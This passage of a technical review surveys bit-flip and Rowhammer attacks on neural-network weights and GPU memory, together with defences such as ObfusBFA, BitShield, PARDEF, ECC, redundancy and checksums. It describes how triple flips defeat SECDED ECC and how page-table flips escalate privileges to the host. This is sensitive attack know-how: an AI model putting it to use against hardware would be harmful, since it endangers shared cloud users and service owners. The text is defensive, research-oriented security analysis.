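Clean accuracy reportedly fell by less than two points, and early exits cut the average running time to 46–59% of the original. The additional classifiers increased the size of a VGG-16 from 58.3 to 65.6 MB but more than tripled that of a small ResNet, from 1.9 to 6.1 MB.

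### Moving the weights to unpredictable places

ObfusBFA randomises where a model's weights sit in memory without changing its output. It inserts layers that pass their input on unchanged and neurons whose weights are all zero. These additions shift the weights that come after them in memory. An attacker who worked out the best bits to flip in the original model then hits other bits, so the attack does little better than random flips.

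Without ObfusBFA, ten bit flips reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 75.84% to 0.10%. With it, accuracy after ten flips was 75.85%. The defence also cut the success rate of targeted attacks from at least 76% to between 0% and 21.4%. It increased the running time of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 by 6.6%.

Yan and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method but not the random layout. This attacker flips every bit within a certain distance of each original target, up to 11 positions on either side. Accuracy fell by as much as 9.3 points on the CIFAR-10 networks, and targeted attacks succeeded at most 22.9% of the time. The narrow range weakens the test, because one dummy neuron adds a whole row of weights, often hundreds, and can push a target far outside it.

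Rahaman and colleagues warn that attackers can reconstruct randomised layouts from side channels such as timing or power use. Yan and colleagues suggest generating a new layout about every ten minutes, since Rowhammer takes dozens of seconds or more to flip the required bits. Hiding the layout may still not be enough, because the attack by Abumandour and colleagues worked without knowledge of any weight values.

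### Faults in the program code

All the checks on weights assume that the program running the network is intact. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *BitShield* that defences designed for weights fail to protect models compiled into standalone programs, where an attacker can also flip bits in the instructions. A flip in a shared mathematics library can damage every model that uses the library.

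Yan and colleagues measured how common such weak points are. They tested 154,554 points in a library where the program chooses between two paths, reversing one choice at a time. Only 85 of the changes lowered the accuracy of an ImageNet ResNet-50, and another 148 made the program crash or hang. Harmful points are rare, but an attacker can search for them in advance, as with weights, and needs to flip only one bit to reverse a choice.

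BitShield adds a guard that monitors gradients while the program runs and stops the program if they leave their expected range. Checksums protect the guard. In the comparison by Yan and colleagues, BitShield stopped 97.9% of attacks on a compiled ResNet-50 and increased running time by 8.22%. They say it does not work for quantised models, which have no usable gradients.

ObfusBFA extends its method to code by inserting instructions that do nothing, which moves the vulnerable instructions to new addresses. In the designers' tests, this restored full accuracy. When the attacker flipped bits over a wider range, accuracy still held, but the program crashed or timed out more often, so the attacker could still interrupt the service.

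### Watching what the layers compute

BARE-AI, published by Rahaman and colleagues in October 2026, looks for the effects of altered weights instead of checking the weights themselves. Counters built into the chip record statistics of each layer's output, such as the share of zeros, the spread of the values and their drift from a stored clean profile. A small classifier on the chip uses these statistics to detect tampering.

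If the classifier raises an alarm, the system looks for the layers whose statistics have shifted most and repairs weights that are unusual for their layer. Suppose the weights in a layer have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.02. A flip that changes 0.005 to −0.123 puts that weight about six standard deviations from the mean, so the repair can identify it and move it back towards normal values. RADAR also relies on original weights being small and altered ones being large, but it sets the whole group to zero.

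Rahaman and colleagues report detection accuracy of up to 98% on image models and between 74% and 95% on language models. Repair brought image models close to their original accuracy but only partly restored language models. The monitoring adds less than 4% to the chip's area, less than 3% to its energy use and about 10% to the delay per inference, or about 6% in a faster setting. These overheads do not grow with the number of flips.

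Unlike a hash, a statistical detector can raise false alarms on an intact model. It may also miss bit flips chosen to keep the statistics normal, much as second classifiers missed adversarial inputs designed to fool them. However, Rahaman and colleagues included adaptive attacks in their tests.

### A defence against several kinds of weight change

Someone who can edit a model file does not have to limit the attack to a few bits. Duan, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks*, published in June, also cover small changes to many weights and coordinated changes to whole channels. Their defence, PARDEF, has three parts:

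- A secret key reorders and rescales the channels without changing what the network computes, which makes sensitive weights harder to find.
- An error-correcting code repairs some altered weights when the model loads.
- During inference, the network runs several times with slight random noise in its weights and averages the results. Uncertain inputs get more runs and a majority vote.

The strongest adaptive attacks targeted all three parts together. With 50 bit flips, they changed 42–50% of previously correct answers. Coordinated channel changes altered 49–70%, and small changes to many weights altered 10–24%. PARDEF lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 5.3 percentage points on the main test networks.

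The code repaired about two thirds of the damaged blocks and detected nearly all the rest but could not repair them. Duan and colleagues state that the system refuses to load a model when it finds damage it cannot repair. A 75-flip attack would almost certainly trigger that refusal, yet they report accuracy for models attacked in this way, so their figures seem to come from a system that loads the damaged models anyway. Always refusing to load these models would stop most of the attacks, but it would also let an attacker keep the model out of service.

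PARDEF performs this check only at loading. The 75 bit flips changed 44–49% of previously correct answers when they came before loading, and 68–75% when they came afterwards, as in a Rowhammer attack on a running model. Duan and colleagues consider such attacks outside the method's scope and recommend hardware protection against them.

### What each defence has to trust

Each of these defences relies on something that the attacker cannot alter or learn.

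| Defence | What it trusts | When it acts | Designed to protect code |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | Signatures, key and spacing in on-chip memory | Whenever weights load for inference | No |
| HASHTAG | Stored hashes and a secret order of weights | During inference, on selected layers | No |
| NeuroPots | A clean copy in protected memory | During inference, on decoys | No |
| DeepNcode | The decoding program | When the program decodes weights | No |
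| Aegis | Unpredictable random numbers | At every inference | No |
| ObfusBFA | A secret layout | When the model or library loads | Yes |
| BitShield | Its guard and the guard's checksums | While the program runs | Yes |
| BARE-AI | Its counters, clean profile and classifier | During inference | No |
| PARDEF | A secret key in protected hardware | At loading, with voting at inference | No |

Velčický and colleagues argue that one extra fault, in the stored checksum, would easily break RADAR. They did not test this, and Li and colleagues had explicitly assumed that the attacker cannot reach on-chip memory. This assumption is reasonable against Rowhammer but less so against voltage disturbances or lasers. DeepNcode relies on the decoding program being in flash memory, as is common in small devices. On a PC or server, programs run from the same kind of main memory that Rowhammer attacks.

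The defences' designers ran all the adaptive tests described here, and most of their comparisons with rivals reuse published figures. The exception is Aegis, which Duan and colleagues reran from its published code. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-32, it lost 17.20 points of clean accuracy, compared with 1.26 in the original paper. They do not explain the difference and caution that it reflects their own test conditions. ProFlip still succeeded less often against Aegis than against any other defence they compared, including their own. That attack was not adapted to Aegis, so the rerun supports the claim that Aegis protects against ordinary bit flips but does not confirm its designers' adaptive results.

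## Error-correcting memory on NVIDIA GPUs

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory covers everything a computer stores, including program code, while most run-time checks cover little besides a model's weights. When the hardware writes a block of data, it calculates a few extra bits from the block and stores them too. When it reads the block back, it uses those bits to check for errors. ECC doesn't require retraining or modifying the network.

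ECC memory commonly uses a SECDED (single-error-correct, double-error-detect) code, which corrects one flipped bit per block and detects two. It cannot reliably detect three flips in the same block.

### How the code repairs one flip and misreads three

The extended Hamming (8,4) code, which stores four data bits in eight, is small enough to work through by hand. The data go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. Positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits, whose values make the number of 1s even in three overlapping groups:

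- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

The eighth bit makes the number of 1s in the whole word even. For the data 1011, the check bits are 0, 1 and 0, and the stored word is 0110011 followed by 0.

If one of the first seven bits flips, the numbers of the failed checks add up to that bit's position. The table shows what happens to this word after one, two and three flips.

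| Positions flipped | Word read | Failed checks | Number of 1s | Decoder's response | Data returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0110011 0 | None | Even | None | 1011 |
| 5 | 0110111 0 | 1 and 4 | Odd | Flips position 5 back | 1011 |
| 5 and 6 | 0110101 0 | 1 and 2 | Even | Reports an error it cannot repair | None |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 0110100 0 | 4 | Odd | Flips position 4 | 1100 |

With two flips, the failed checks point to position 3, where nothing is wrong. But the number of 1s is still even, and a single flip would have made it odd, so the decoder detects that this is not a single error. With three flips, the number is odd again and the word looks like one with a single error in position 4. The decoder changes that bit, returns the wrong data and records a successful correction.

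This happens because any two of the code's valid words differ in at least four bits. After one flip, the word is still closest to the original. Two flips leave it halfway between valid words. Three flips leave it one bit away from a different valid word, which the decoder then outputs.

Half of the stored bits in this small code are check bits, but larger blocks need proportionally fewer. A SECDED code with r check bits can cover at most 2^(r−1) bits, including the check bits themselves. Four check bits can therefore cover 8 bits in total, and eight can cover 128.

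### GPUHammer: one flip in a 16-bit weight

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first Rowhammer bit flips in the memory of a separate graphics card. They used an RTX A6000, an NVIDIA workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. ECC was off, as it is by default on such cards. They tested four of the card's memory banks, which are blocks of rows that operate separately, for 30 hours each and produced eight flips, with at least one in each tested bank and no two in the same row.

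They then used four of these flips, all from 0 to 1, against five ImageNet classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same card. Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit of a weight, and either one alone ruined the accuracy of every network. With one of them, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 80.26% to 0.08%, and the average over the five networks fell from 71.26% to 0.08%. The other two flips hit mantissa bits and never lowered accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

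These figures are the worst of 50 attempts per network, with the flip hitting a different weight each time. Eight attempts were enough for an average loss of more than 99% of the original accuracy. One flip was enough here because of the number format, whereas Rakin and colleagues had needed at least 11 to ruin ImageNet networks with 8-bit weights. With 32-bit weights, the attack did little damage because none of the eight flips found lined up with the top exponent bit. Lin and colleagues expected a longer search to find flips that did.

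### NVIDIA's first advice and its cost

All eight flips were isolated, so a SECDED code would have corrected every one. NVIDIA pointed out in a July 2025 security notice that the attack had worked only with ECC off and that turning it on mitigated the problem (quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026). On newer cards with ECC built into their memory chips, this ECC is always active, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

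On the A6000, ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 GB of the 48 GB. Lin and colleagues also found that it slowed machine-learning workloads by 3% to 10% and reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12%. RADAR's signatures slowed a ResNet-18 by less than 2%, but they protect only the weights.

The advice was sound for the existing attack, but on the *GPUHammer* website, Lin and colleagues warned that future attacks might flip several bits in one block and get past the ECC in newer cards. Researchers had already defeated ECC in ordinary server memory in 2019 and again in 2025.

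### Using flips to take over the computer

Three papers from 2026 describe attacks that flip bits in page tables instead of weights. A page table records which part of physical memory each program's addresses refer to. A flip that changes an entry may let a program reach memory that belongs to someone else. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes how an attacker used this method to read and write any part of the GPU's memory, and then took control of the host computer. This is a form of *privilege escalation*, in which an ordinary program gains an administrator's powers.

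The attacks in the other two papers, *GDDRHammer* and *GeForge*, also gained full control of the host, but they require the IOMMU to be off, as it is by default (Schneier on Security, *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, 2026). This hardware limits which parts of the computer's main memory a device such as a GPU can reach. GPUBreach worked even with the IOMMU on.

An attacker who can write to any part of GPU memory can overwrite as many weights as they like with ordinary write operations, instead of flipping them one at a time. Training a network to withstand more flips does not stop such an attacker, and run-time checks help only if the attacker cannot reach the checking program and its records.

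ECC blocked these attacks too, because the bit flips were too sparse to overwhelm it. The attacks produced between 18 and 758 flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer.

### GPUThor: enough flips to put two in one block

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher number of flips. With ECC off, tests of four banks on each of four workstation cards produced roughly 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte. The highest rate is about two-thirds of the 550,000 per gigabyte that an earlier attack achieved on ordinary computer memory.

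What matters for ECC is how often two flips land in the same protected block. If n flips fall at random among m blocks, the expected number of pairs is about

n² / 2m

An A6000 bank contains about 8.4 million blocks of 16 bytes. GDDRHammer produced about 95 flips per bank, which gives an expected 0.0005 pairs of flips in the same block per bank, or about one pair for every five cards. GPUHammer's two flips per bank give about one pair for every 11,000 cards, while GPUThor's 14,311 give about 12 pairs per bank. GPUThor produced 151 times as many flips as GDDRHammer, but its expected number of pairs is almost 23,000 times as high because pairs increase with the square of the number of flips.

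The table compares this estimate with the double flips that Lin and colleagues found. The last three columns are totals for the four banks tested on each card.

| Card | Flips per GB | Flips per bank | Double flips expected by chance | Double flips found | Triple flips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 14,311 | 49 | 53 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 23,597 | 266 | 306 | 2 |
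| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 4,689 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 4,548 | 10 | 13 | 0 |

The four cards had 387 double flips in total, not many more than the 335 or so expected by chance. The density of flips therefore explains most of the double flips, and an attacker does not need a special way to place two flips together. Triple flips are much rarer. The researchers found two in the four A5000 banks, where about 0.5 would be expected by chance.

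### How NVIDIA's code is laid out

NVIDIA does not publish the details of its ECC, so the 16-byte block in these counts is an assumption. Earlier research suggested that the cards store two check bytes for every 32 bytes of data. In tests with ECC on, Lin and colleagues found that every uncorrectable error involved at least two flips within 32 bytes, but that the card sometimes corrected two simultaneous flips within 32 bytes. They concluded that each 32-byte unit contains two separate SECDED codes, each with one check byte for 16 bytes of data.

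The proposed layout cannot be exactly right. It has 128 data bits and one check byte, or 136 bits in total, but a SECDED (single-error-correcting, double-error-detecting) code with eight check bits can cover at most 128 bits, including the check bits. Either the real code is arranged differently, or it fails to detect some double flips.

With 32-byte blocks, the same flips would include 782 doubles and four triples, about twice as many. The main conclusion does not depend on block size, because the researchers also observed the card under attack with ECC on.

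### What happened with ECC on

That test covered only the A6000, which the researchers owned. They had rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that had ECC off and gave customers no way to turn it on, so those customers could not have followed NVIDIA's advice.

Hammering four banks of the A6000 for about a day each produced 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct and one that it silently miscorrected, or about one uncorrectable error per hour. The Hacker News reports one every two hours, based on 11 errors in one bank over a day, and CyberInsider (2026) repeats that rate. For the more vulnerable A5000, Lin and colleagues estimate one error every 20 minutes.

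An uncorrectable error on these cards stops every program on the GPU until someone resets the GPU. If a cloud service needs 18 minutes to recover each time, an attacker can keep the card out of use for 22.7% of the day. The card also permanently replaces the affected memory row with a spare. Each memory bank has eight spare rows, and after a ninth error the card marks itself as defective. The A6000 reached that point within 18 hours. The researchers point out that a dishonest owner could use this to get a free replacement.

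They also escalated privileges in two ways with ECC on. One used the silent error. As in the last row of the (8,4) table, three bits flipped, the card treated them as a single correctable error, and its repair flipped a fourth. Nothing crashed, and the attacker gained control of the host even with the IOMMU on.

The other way used double flips, which the card did detect. But the card took about 10 milliseconds to stop the running programs, and they could still use the corrupted data during that time. The card had also attempted a repair, so each error left between two and 13 wrong bits, about five on average. Of the 94 errors, 26 were suitable for the attack. This version needed the IOMMU to be off.

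ECC slowed the attack. Finding suitable bit flips took about four days with ECC on, whereas the entire attack took 1.1 minutes with it off. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) states that the attack took over the host from all four cards with ECC on, but the paper demonstrates this only for the A6000.

### What ECC still does for a neural network

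Lin and colleagues demonstrated crashes and privilege escalation with ECC enabled. They did not report using bit flips to lower a model's accuracy under ECC, as GPUHammer had done without it.

Their counts suggest that doing so directly would be difficult. With ECC off, four A6000 banks had about 57,000 flips, any of which could have changed a weight unnoticed. With ECC on, four banks had 94 detected errors and one silent error. For a stored model, ECC therefore turns most attacks on integrity into attacks on availability, because the service stops instead of giving wrong answers.

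A silent error might not harm the model. A 16-byte block can hold eight 16-bit weights, so only eight of its 128 bits are top exponent bits. Four wrong bits at random positions have about a 23% chance of including at least one top exponent bit, and the damage is severe only if that bit changes from 0 to 1. One silent error is also not enough to estimate how often they occur.

The more serious, indirect threat to the model is that an attacker who takes over the host can replace the weights or the program that runs them. ECC will not detect the change, because the hardware calculates new check bits for every ordinary write.

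### Cards with other kinds of memory

Many data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. None of these studies produced a bit flip in HBM. Lin and colleagues found none on an A100 in 2025, and the GPUThor tests found none on an A30. GPUThor also produced no flips on the RTX 4090, which uses GDDR6X, or on several GDDR6 cards, including the A10 and L4. According to CyberInsider, NVIDIA also says that tests on GDDR6X and HBM2e, a version of HBM, produced no flips.

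The GPUThor tests are limited evidence that these cards are safe, because the tests covered only 1 GB of memory on each card and used an attack developed for the four vulnerable models. Lin and colleagues say that these cards may have different built-in defences, which a more sophisticated attack might defeat, or may not be vulnerable at all.

On-die ECC, in which the memory chip corrects errors internally before sending out the data, makes a negative result even harder to interpret. The H100's HBM3 and the RTX 5090's GDDR7 both have it. On-die ECC can repair single flips before researchers see them, so a chip with no visible flips may still have many. If an attack produces several flips in one block, the chip can miscorrect them. Researchers have already produced flips in DDR5, a recent type of main memory, despite its on-die ECC.

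Newer GPUs also handle detected errors better. NVIDIA lists error containment and dynamic page offlining among the recovery features of its Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell generations. On the A100 and later server cards, these can confine a fault to the program it affects, so one customer's error doesn't stop other customers' work. The four workstation cards in the GPUThor study are also Ampere cards but lack error containment.

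These features act only on errors that ECC detects. The server cards still use a code of SECDED strength, so Lin and colleagues argue that triple flips would allow privilege escalation there too. The Next Web treats the A100 as an open question for this reason. The argument is conditional, though, because nobody has yet produced even a single visible flip in an A100's memory.

### Who is exposed

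All of these attacks require the attacker to run their own program on the GPU, but without special privileges. The clearest case is a cloud service whose customers take turns on one card. A single-user machine is also at risk if it runs untrusted code, and The Next Web cites packages downloaded by training scripts and AI agents working in sandboxes as examples. It also reported that the researchers would release their attack code on 15 November 2026.

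OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for research, told its members to give priority to multi-user systems, cards with GDDR6 and machines where users can run any GPU program. Its bulletin also summarises the notice that NVIDIA published in August 2026. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but no longer as a complete defence. It advises operators to:

- turn on the IOMMU and check that it is working
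- watch for memory errors, unexpected resets and row replacements
- review how customers share GPUs
- use data-centre products where they need greater assurance

A driver update alone does not fully fix the problem.

The notice says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. The experiments support only the claim that it substantially limits the route. Of the 27 errors suitable for privilege escalation on the A6000, 26 required the IOMMU to be off, but the silent error worked with it on.

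Separating customers protects against a different part of the threat. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides a card's memory channels between customers, and its confidential computing mode gives one customer the whole card. In 2025 Lin and colleagues argued that both would stop one customer from damaging another's weights, because the two customers' data would never share a memory bank. They did not test this, and they made the argument before the attacks on page tables. Those attacks can work on a machine with only one customer, so the host still needs protection even when customers are separated.

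Monitoring may be more useful than its place in the list suggests. An attack that produces thousands of flips per bank also produces thousands of corrected errors, and the four days of preparation give an administrator time to notice them. But the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand and then largely stops increasing, so an administrator would have to watch for the initial rise. Silent errors also don't trigger row replacement, which might otherwise reveal the attack later.

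For future hardware, Lin and colleagues suggest stronger codes such as Chipkill, which can correct more than one flipped bit but would need more memory and bandwidth than ECC already uses. They also suggest preventing flips with methods such as Per-Row Activation Counting, which counts how often the computer opens each memory row so that the memory can refresh the neighbours of a heavily used row before they lose their charge. Designers developed most such defences for ordinary computer memory, and their effect on a GPU's speed and memory capacity is still unknown.

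## Duplicated and checked computation

ECC protects stored data, but a processor can still compute a wrong result from correct data, for example because a circuit has aged or a particle has struck the chip. One remedy is to repeat the computation. *Dual modular redundancy* runs it twice and raises an alarm if the results differ. *Triple modular redundancy* runs three copies and takes the majority answer, so the system can continue if one copy fails.

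### Three copies and a vote

Suppose each copy gives a wrong answer with probability p, independently of the others. The vote can fail only if at least two copies are wrong. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three with probability p³, so

P(vote fails) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If p = 0.01, the vote fails with probability 0.000298, about 34 times less often than a single copy. The benefit shrinks as p grows and disappears at p = 0.5, above which the vote fails more often than a single copy. The formula slightly overstates the risk, because two wrong copies may disagree with each other, which would at least reveal the problem.

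Running two additional copies of a network takes 200% more computation. In *Towards an Agile Design Methodology for Efficient, Reliable, and Secure ML Systems*, Dave, Marchisio and colleagues (2022) describe dual and triple redundancy as highly effective but too demanding for small devices, because neural networks already need so much computation. In *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020) give the example of a self-driving car that must process a camera frame every 33 milliseconds. If its object detector needs 25.5 milliseconds, there is time for less than 30% more computation to protect it. Duplicating only the most vulnerable parts of a network would use just about all of that time, and in their comparison it caught only about 60% of the failures.

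### Failures that the copies share

The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. Suppose that one run in a thousand also suffers a fault that makes all three copies wrong together. The vote then fails with probability 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000298, or about 0.0013, more than four times as often as before. Making the individual copies more reliable would hardly help, because most of the failures come from the shared fault.

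If three processors read the weights from the same memory, a single bit flip there changes all three results in the same way, so voting does not detect the error. Giving each processor its own copy of the weights forces an attacker to alter at least two copies, but triples the memory needed for them.

Keeping three identical networks in separate memory does not protect against adversarial inputs, because all three compute the same function and an image that fools one fools them all. In voting over noisy or purified copies of an image, the network receives a different input each time, so its answers can differ.

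### How a small network checks a large one

*DeepDyve* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) replaces the second full copy with a much smaller network, the checker. Both networks classify every input. If they agree, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise, the large network runs again, and the system accepts its second answer even if the checker still disagrees.

This makes the extra computation

overhead = s + (1 − c)

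where s is the checker's computation as a share of the large network's, and c is the share of inputs on which the two agree when nothing is wrong. The formula ignores recomputation after real faults, which are rare. A checker with s = 1% that agrees on 80% of inputs costs 21%, because the large network has to run again so often. One with s = 5% and 92% agreement costs 13%, and one with s = 10% and 94% agreement costs 16%. The cheapest checker is therefore neither the smallest nor the most accurate.

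To find the best size for the checker, Li and colleagues multiplied the width of every layer by a factor α, which multiplies the computation by about α². Agreement between the two networks roughly followed c = b − a/α, where a and b are constants fitted to a few trial checkers. The overhead is then α² + 1 − b + a/α, which is smallest at α = ∛(a/2). On CIFAR-10, a was 0.003, so the best checker was about 0.11 times as wide as the original. They trained it to imitate the large network's outputs, including its mistakes, because every disagreement triggers a recomputation. The overhead was 9.18%, of which 8.38 percentage points came from recomputing images on which the networks disagreed without any fault.

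Merging classes that the checker confuses can reduce overhead a little further. A checker that treats "cat" and "dog" as one class triggers fewer needless recomputations, but it can no longer detect a fault that changes the output from "cat" to "dog". When Li and colleagues gave some errors much less weight than others, merging reduced the CIFAR-10 overhead from 9.18% to 6.88%, while the weighted share of failures caught fell from 86.94% to 86.12%. When all errors counted equally, merging barely reduced the overhead.

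The table gives the results with all errors counted equally. The networks used 8-bit weights, and a failure means flipped bits changed the predicted class. The targeted flips come from the 2019 attack by Rakin and colleagues.

| Test set | Extra computation | Random flips: failures caught | Random flips: failures missed | Targeted flips: failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.11% | 75.94% | 24.06% | 97.85% |
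| German traffic signs | 2.56% | 94.93% | 5.07% | 99.21% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.42% | 80.79% | 19.21% | 99.63% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36.84% | 82.98% | 17.02% | 99.98% |

According to the paper's summary, the method removes 90% of the risk for around 10% more computation. Of the four networks, only the traffic-sign network did better than that. The CIFAR-100 network reached 90.66% coverage at 9.88% overhead only when Li and colleagues ignored errors in the three quarters of classes where the original network was least precise.

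### What the checker misses

The checker misses a fault that changes the large network's answer to match its own. For example, if the large network correctly labels a picture "cat" and the checker wrongly labels it "dog", a fault that changes the large network's label to "dog" makes the two agree. On CIFAR-10, random faults most often changed the label to a class that resembles the correct one, and cats and dogs were the most common pair. Small networks also confuse these classes, which probably explains why the checker caught only 76% of failures although it agreed with the large network on almost 92% of images.

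Targeted flips were easier to catch than random ones, and Li and colleagues observed that they changed the network's internal values more. But the attack was designed to ruin the large network, without accounting for the checker. Li and colleagues discuss attacks on both networks but don't run one. They calculate that if random faults hit both, the wrong answers would coincide 8.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.49% on Tiny-ImageNet. These figures are a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who can push both networks towards the same chosen class. Li and colleagues consider precise, simultaneous faults in two networks very hard to achieve, and suggest putting the checker in protected hardware, which is practical because the checker is small.

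A more serious limitation is the assumption that the fault will be gone when the large network runs again. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker needs minutes to prepare a Rowhammer attack and so cannot repeat it in time. But the attacker doesn't need to repeat it, because a flipped weight stays flipped until something overwrites it. The checker may detect the disagreement, but the second run uses the same damaged weights and the system accepts the same wrong answer. The 97.85% is therefore a detection rate. To recover, the system would also have to reload the weights from a clean copy before recomputing. Rerunning the large network doesn't help against adversarial inputs either, because it produces the same wrong answer again even if the checker is not fooled.

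### Clipping values that should not occur

Ranger, the method of Chen and colleagues, relies on the fact that a fault usually has to change a value enormously to change the final answer. Before deployment, they run a fifth of the training images through the network and record the largest value each activation function produces. In use, Ranger reduces any larger value to that maximum, without repeating any computation.

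Clipping only the outputs of activation functions would let some large errors through. If one function never produces more than 10 and the next never more than 1,000, a fault between them could change a 2 to 1,026, and the second limit would still let 1,000 through. Ranger therefore also applies the first limit to simple operations that follow the function, such as taking the maximum of neighbouring values, which reduces the 1,026 to 10. The result is still wrong, but the network can usually tolerate an error that small. In one driving network, a fault changed the predicted steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47°. With Ranger, the angle was 156.91°.

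Across six image classifiers, one random bit flip in a computed value changed the answer 14.92% of the time without Ranger and 0.44% with it. For two steering networks, which must output an exact number instead of a class, the rate fell from 23.76% to 2.49%. Ranger did not reduce any network's accuracy when there were no faults. It required 0.53% more arithmetic operations, but the measured running time rose about 2.4%, from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds.

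These results apply to random faults during computation. Chen and colleagues assumed that ECC or similar protection covers the memory, and they left out faults in the last layer, where clipping did not help. They also used 16- and 32-bit numbers, in which one bit flip can produce a huge value. They expected the method to work with 8-bit networks too, but the DeepDyve experiments cast doubt on this. Li and colleagues tested a similar check that raises an alarm when a value exceeds its normal range by more than 10%. In 8-bit networks it caught only 3% to 13% of the failures from random flips, because most of the faulty values stayed within the normal range. Clipping at the limit would also leave those values unchanged. Against targeted flips, the same check caught 99.92% of failures on Tiny-ImageNet and 0.12% on traffic signs, so its effectiveness depends heavily on the network. An attacker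 who knows the limits could also look for flips that keep values within them.

### Checksums on matrix products

Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication, and a product can be checked without computing it again. *Algorithm-based fault tolerance* does this with checksums. *Anatomy of High-Performance GEMM with Online Fault Tolerance on GPUs* (2023) traces the first such method for matrix multiplication to 1984.

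Let A hold a layer's inputs, one input per row, and let B hold its weights:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], AB = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

Adding the rows of A gives the checksum row [4, 6]. Multiplying this row by B gives

[4×5 + 6×7, 4×6 + 6×8] = [62, 72]

The columns of the product must have the same sums, and they do: 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. If a fault changes the 43 to 47, the first column adds up to 66 and the check fails.

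A second checksum can locate the error. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these sums gives 41 and 93, the row sums the product should have. After the fault, the second row adds up to 97. The error must therefore be in the second row and first column, and subtracting the excess of 4 restores the 43.

Multiplying two n × n matrices the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, and each checksum adds about n². With n = 1,000, one checksum adds 0.1%. *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs* (2021) describes a check that takes even less computation and compares only two numbers. If the columns of the first matrix sum to 4 and 6, and the rows of the second sum to 11 and 15, then all the entries of the product should add up to 4×11 + 6×15 = 134. A different total shows that there is an error but not where it is.

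None of these checks detects a weight that changed before the hardware computed the checksum. Suppose a bit flip turns the 8 in B into −120. The second column of the product becomes −234 and −462, which add up to −696. The checksum row gives 4×6 + 6×(−120), which is also −696, because the hardware correctly multiplied the wrong weights. The defender can catch the flip by storing the row sums of B, 11 and 15, before deployment. The first row of the product should then add up to 41, but it adds up to −215. These stored sums serve the same purpose as RADAR's weight signatures and need the same protection from tampering. An adversarial input passes all these checks, because the expected sums are calculated from the altered input.

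*Making Convolutions Resilient via Algorithm-Based Error Detection Techniques* (2020) points out that checksums work only for linear operations and that the sums can overflow in low-precision formats. Language models already spend most of their text-generation time waiting for memory, and *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) notes that checksums add memory accesses and require changes to a great deal of GPU code. It proposes checking only selected layers, since later layers correct many errors.

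*Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) examines a simpler test. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an entry of the product can be no larger than the length of its row in A times the length of its column in B. For the 43 above, these lengths are 5 and about 8.602, so the limit is about 43.01. The faulty 47 exceeds it, but a faulty 40 would pass. The limit is usually much looser for the long rows and columns of a real layer. The paper still recommends checksums for the small calculation that selects which parts of a mixture-of-experts model process each word.

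### Silent errors in data centres

These methods mainly address *silent data corruption*, in which hardware gives a wrong result without any error signal. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Meta training run on 16,000 GPUs that had a hardware failure every 2.78 hours. About 1.4% of these failures were due to silent GPU errors, or roughly one every eight days. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues) describes a detector that slowed training by 0.86% and found 13 faulty GPUs and 18 incidents in a production deployment covering 35 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 16,000 GPUs would have an incident about every five days.

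Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Their findings conflict with several assumptions behind the cheaper defences:

- The faults were not passing events. The same GPU could corrupt job after job, and its error rate usually rose over time. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the work that had exposed a fault, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million runs.
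- Some errors were tiny. One GPU's results were off by less than 0.001 on average, which clipping cannot catch. A single error of that size may do no harm, but training can accumulate many.
- The errors were not confined to matrix products. On six of the 23 GPUs, the first error appeared while the GPU was normalising, averaging or moving data, which matrix checksums do not cover.

ECC counters, temperatures and clock speeds all looked normal. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs, because many faults appeared only with particular operations and input values. Testing new hardware would not be enough either, since only a quarter of the faults appeared before deployment and 40% emerged after about a year.

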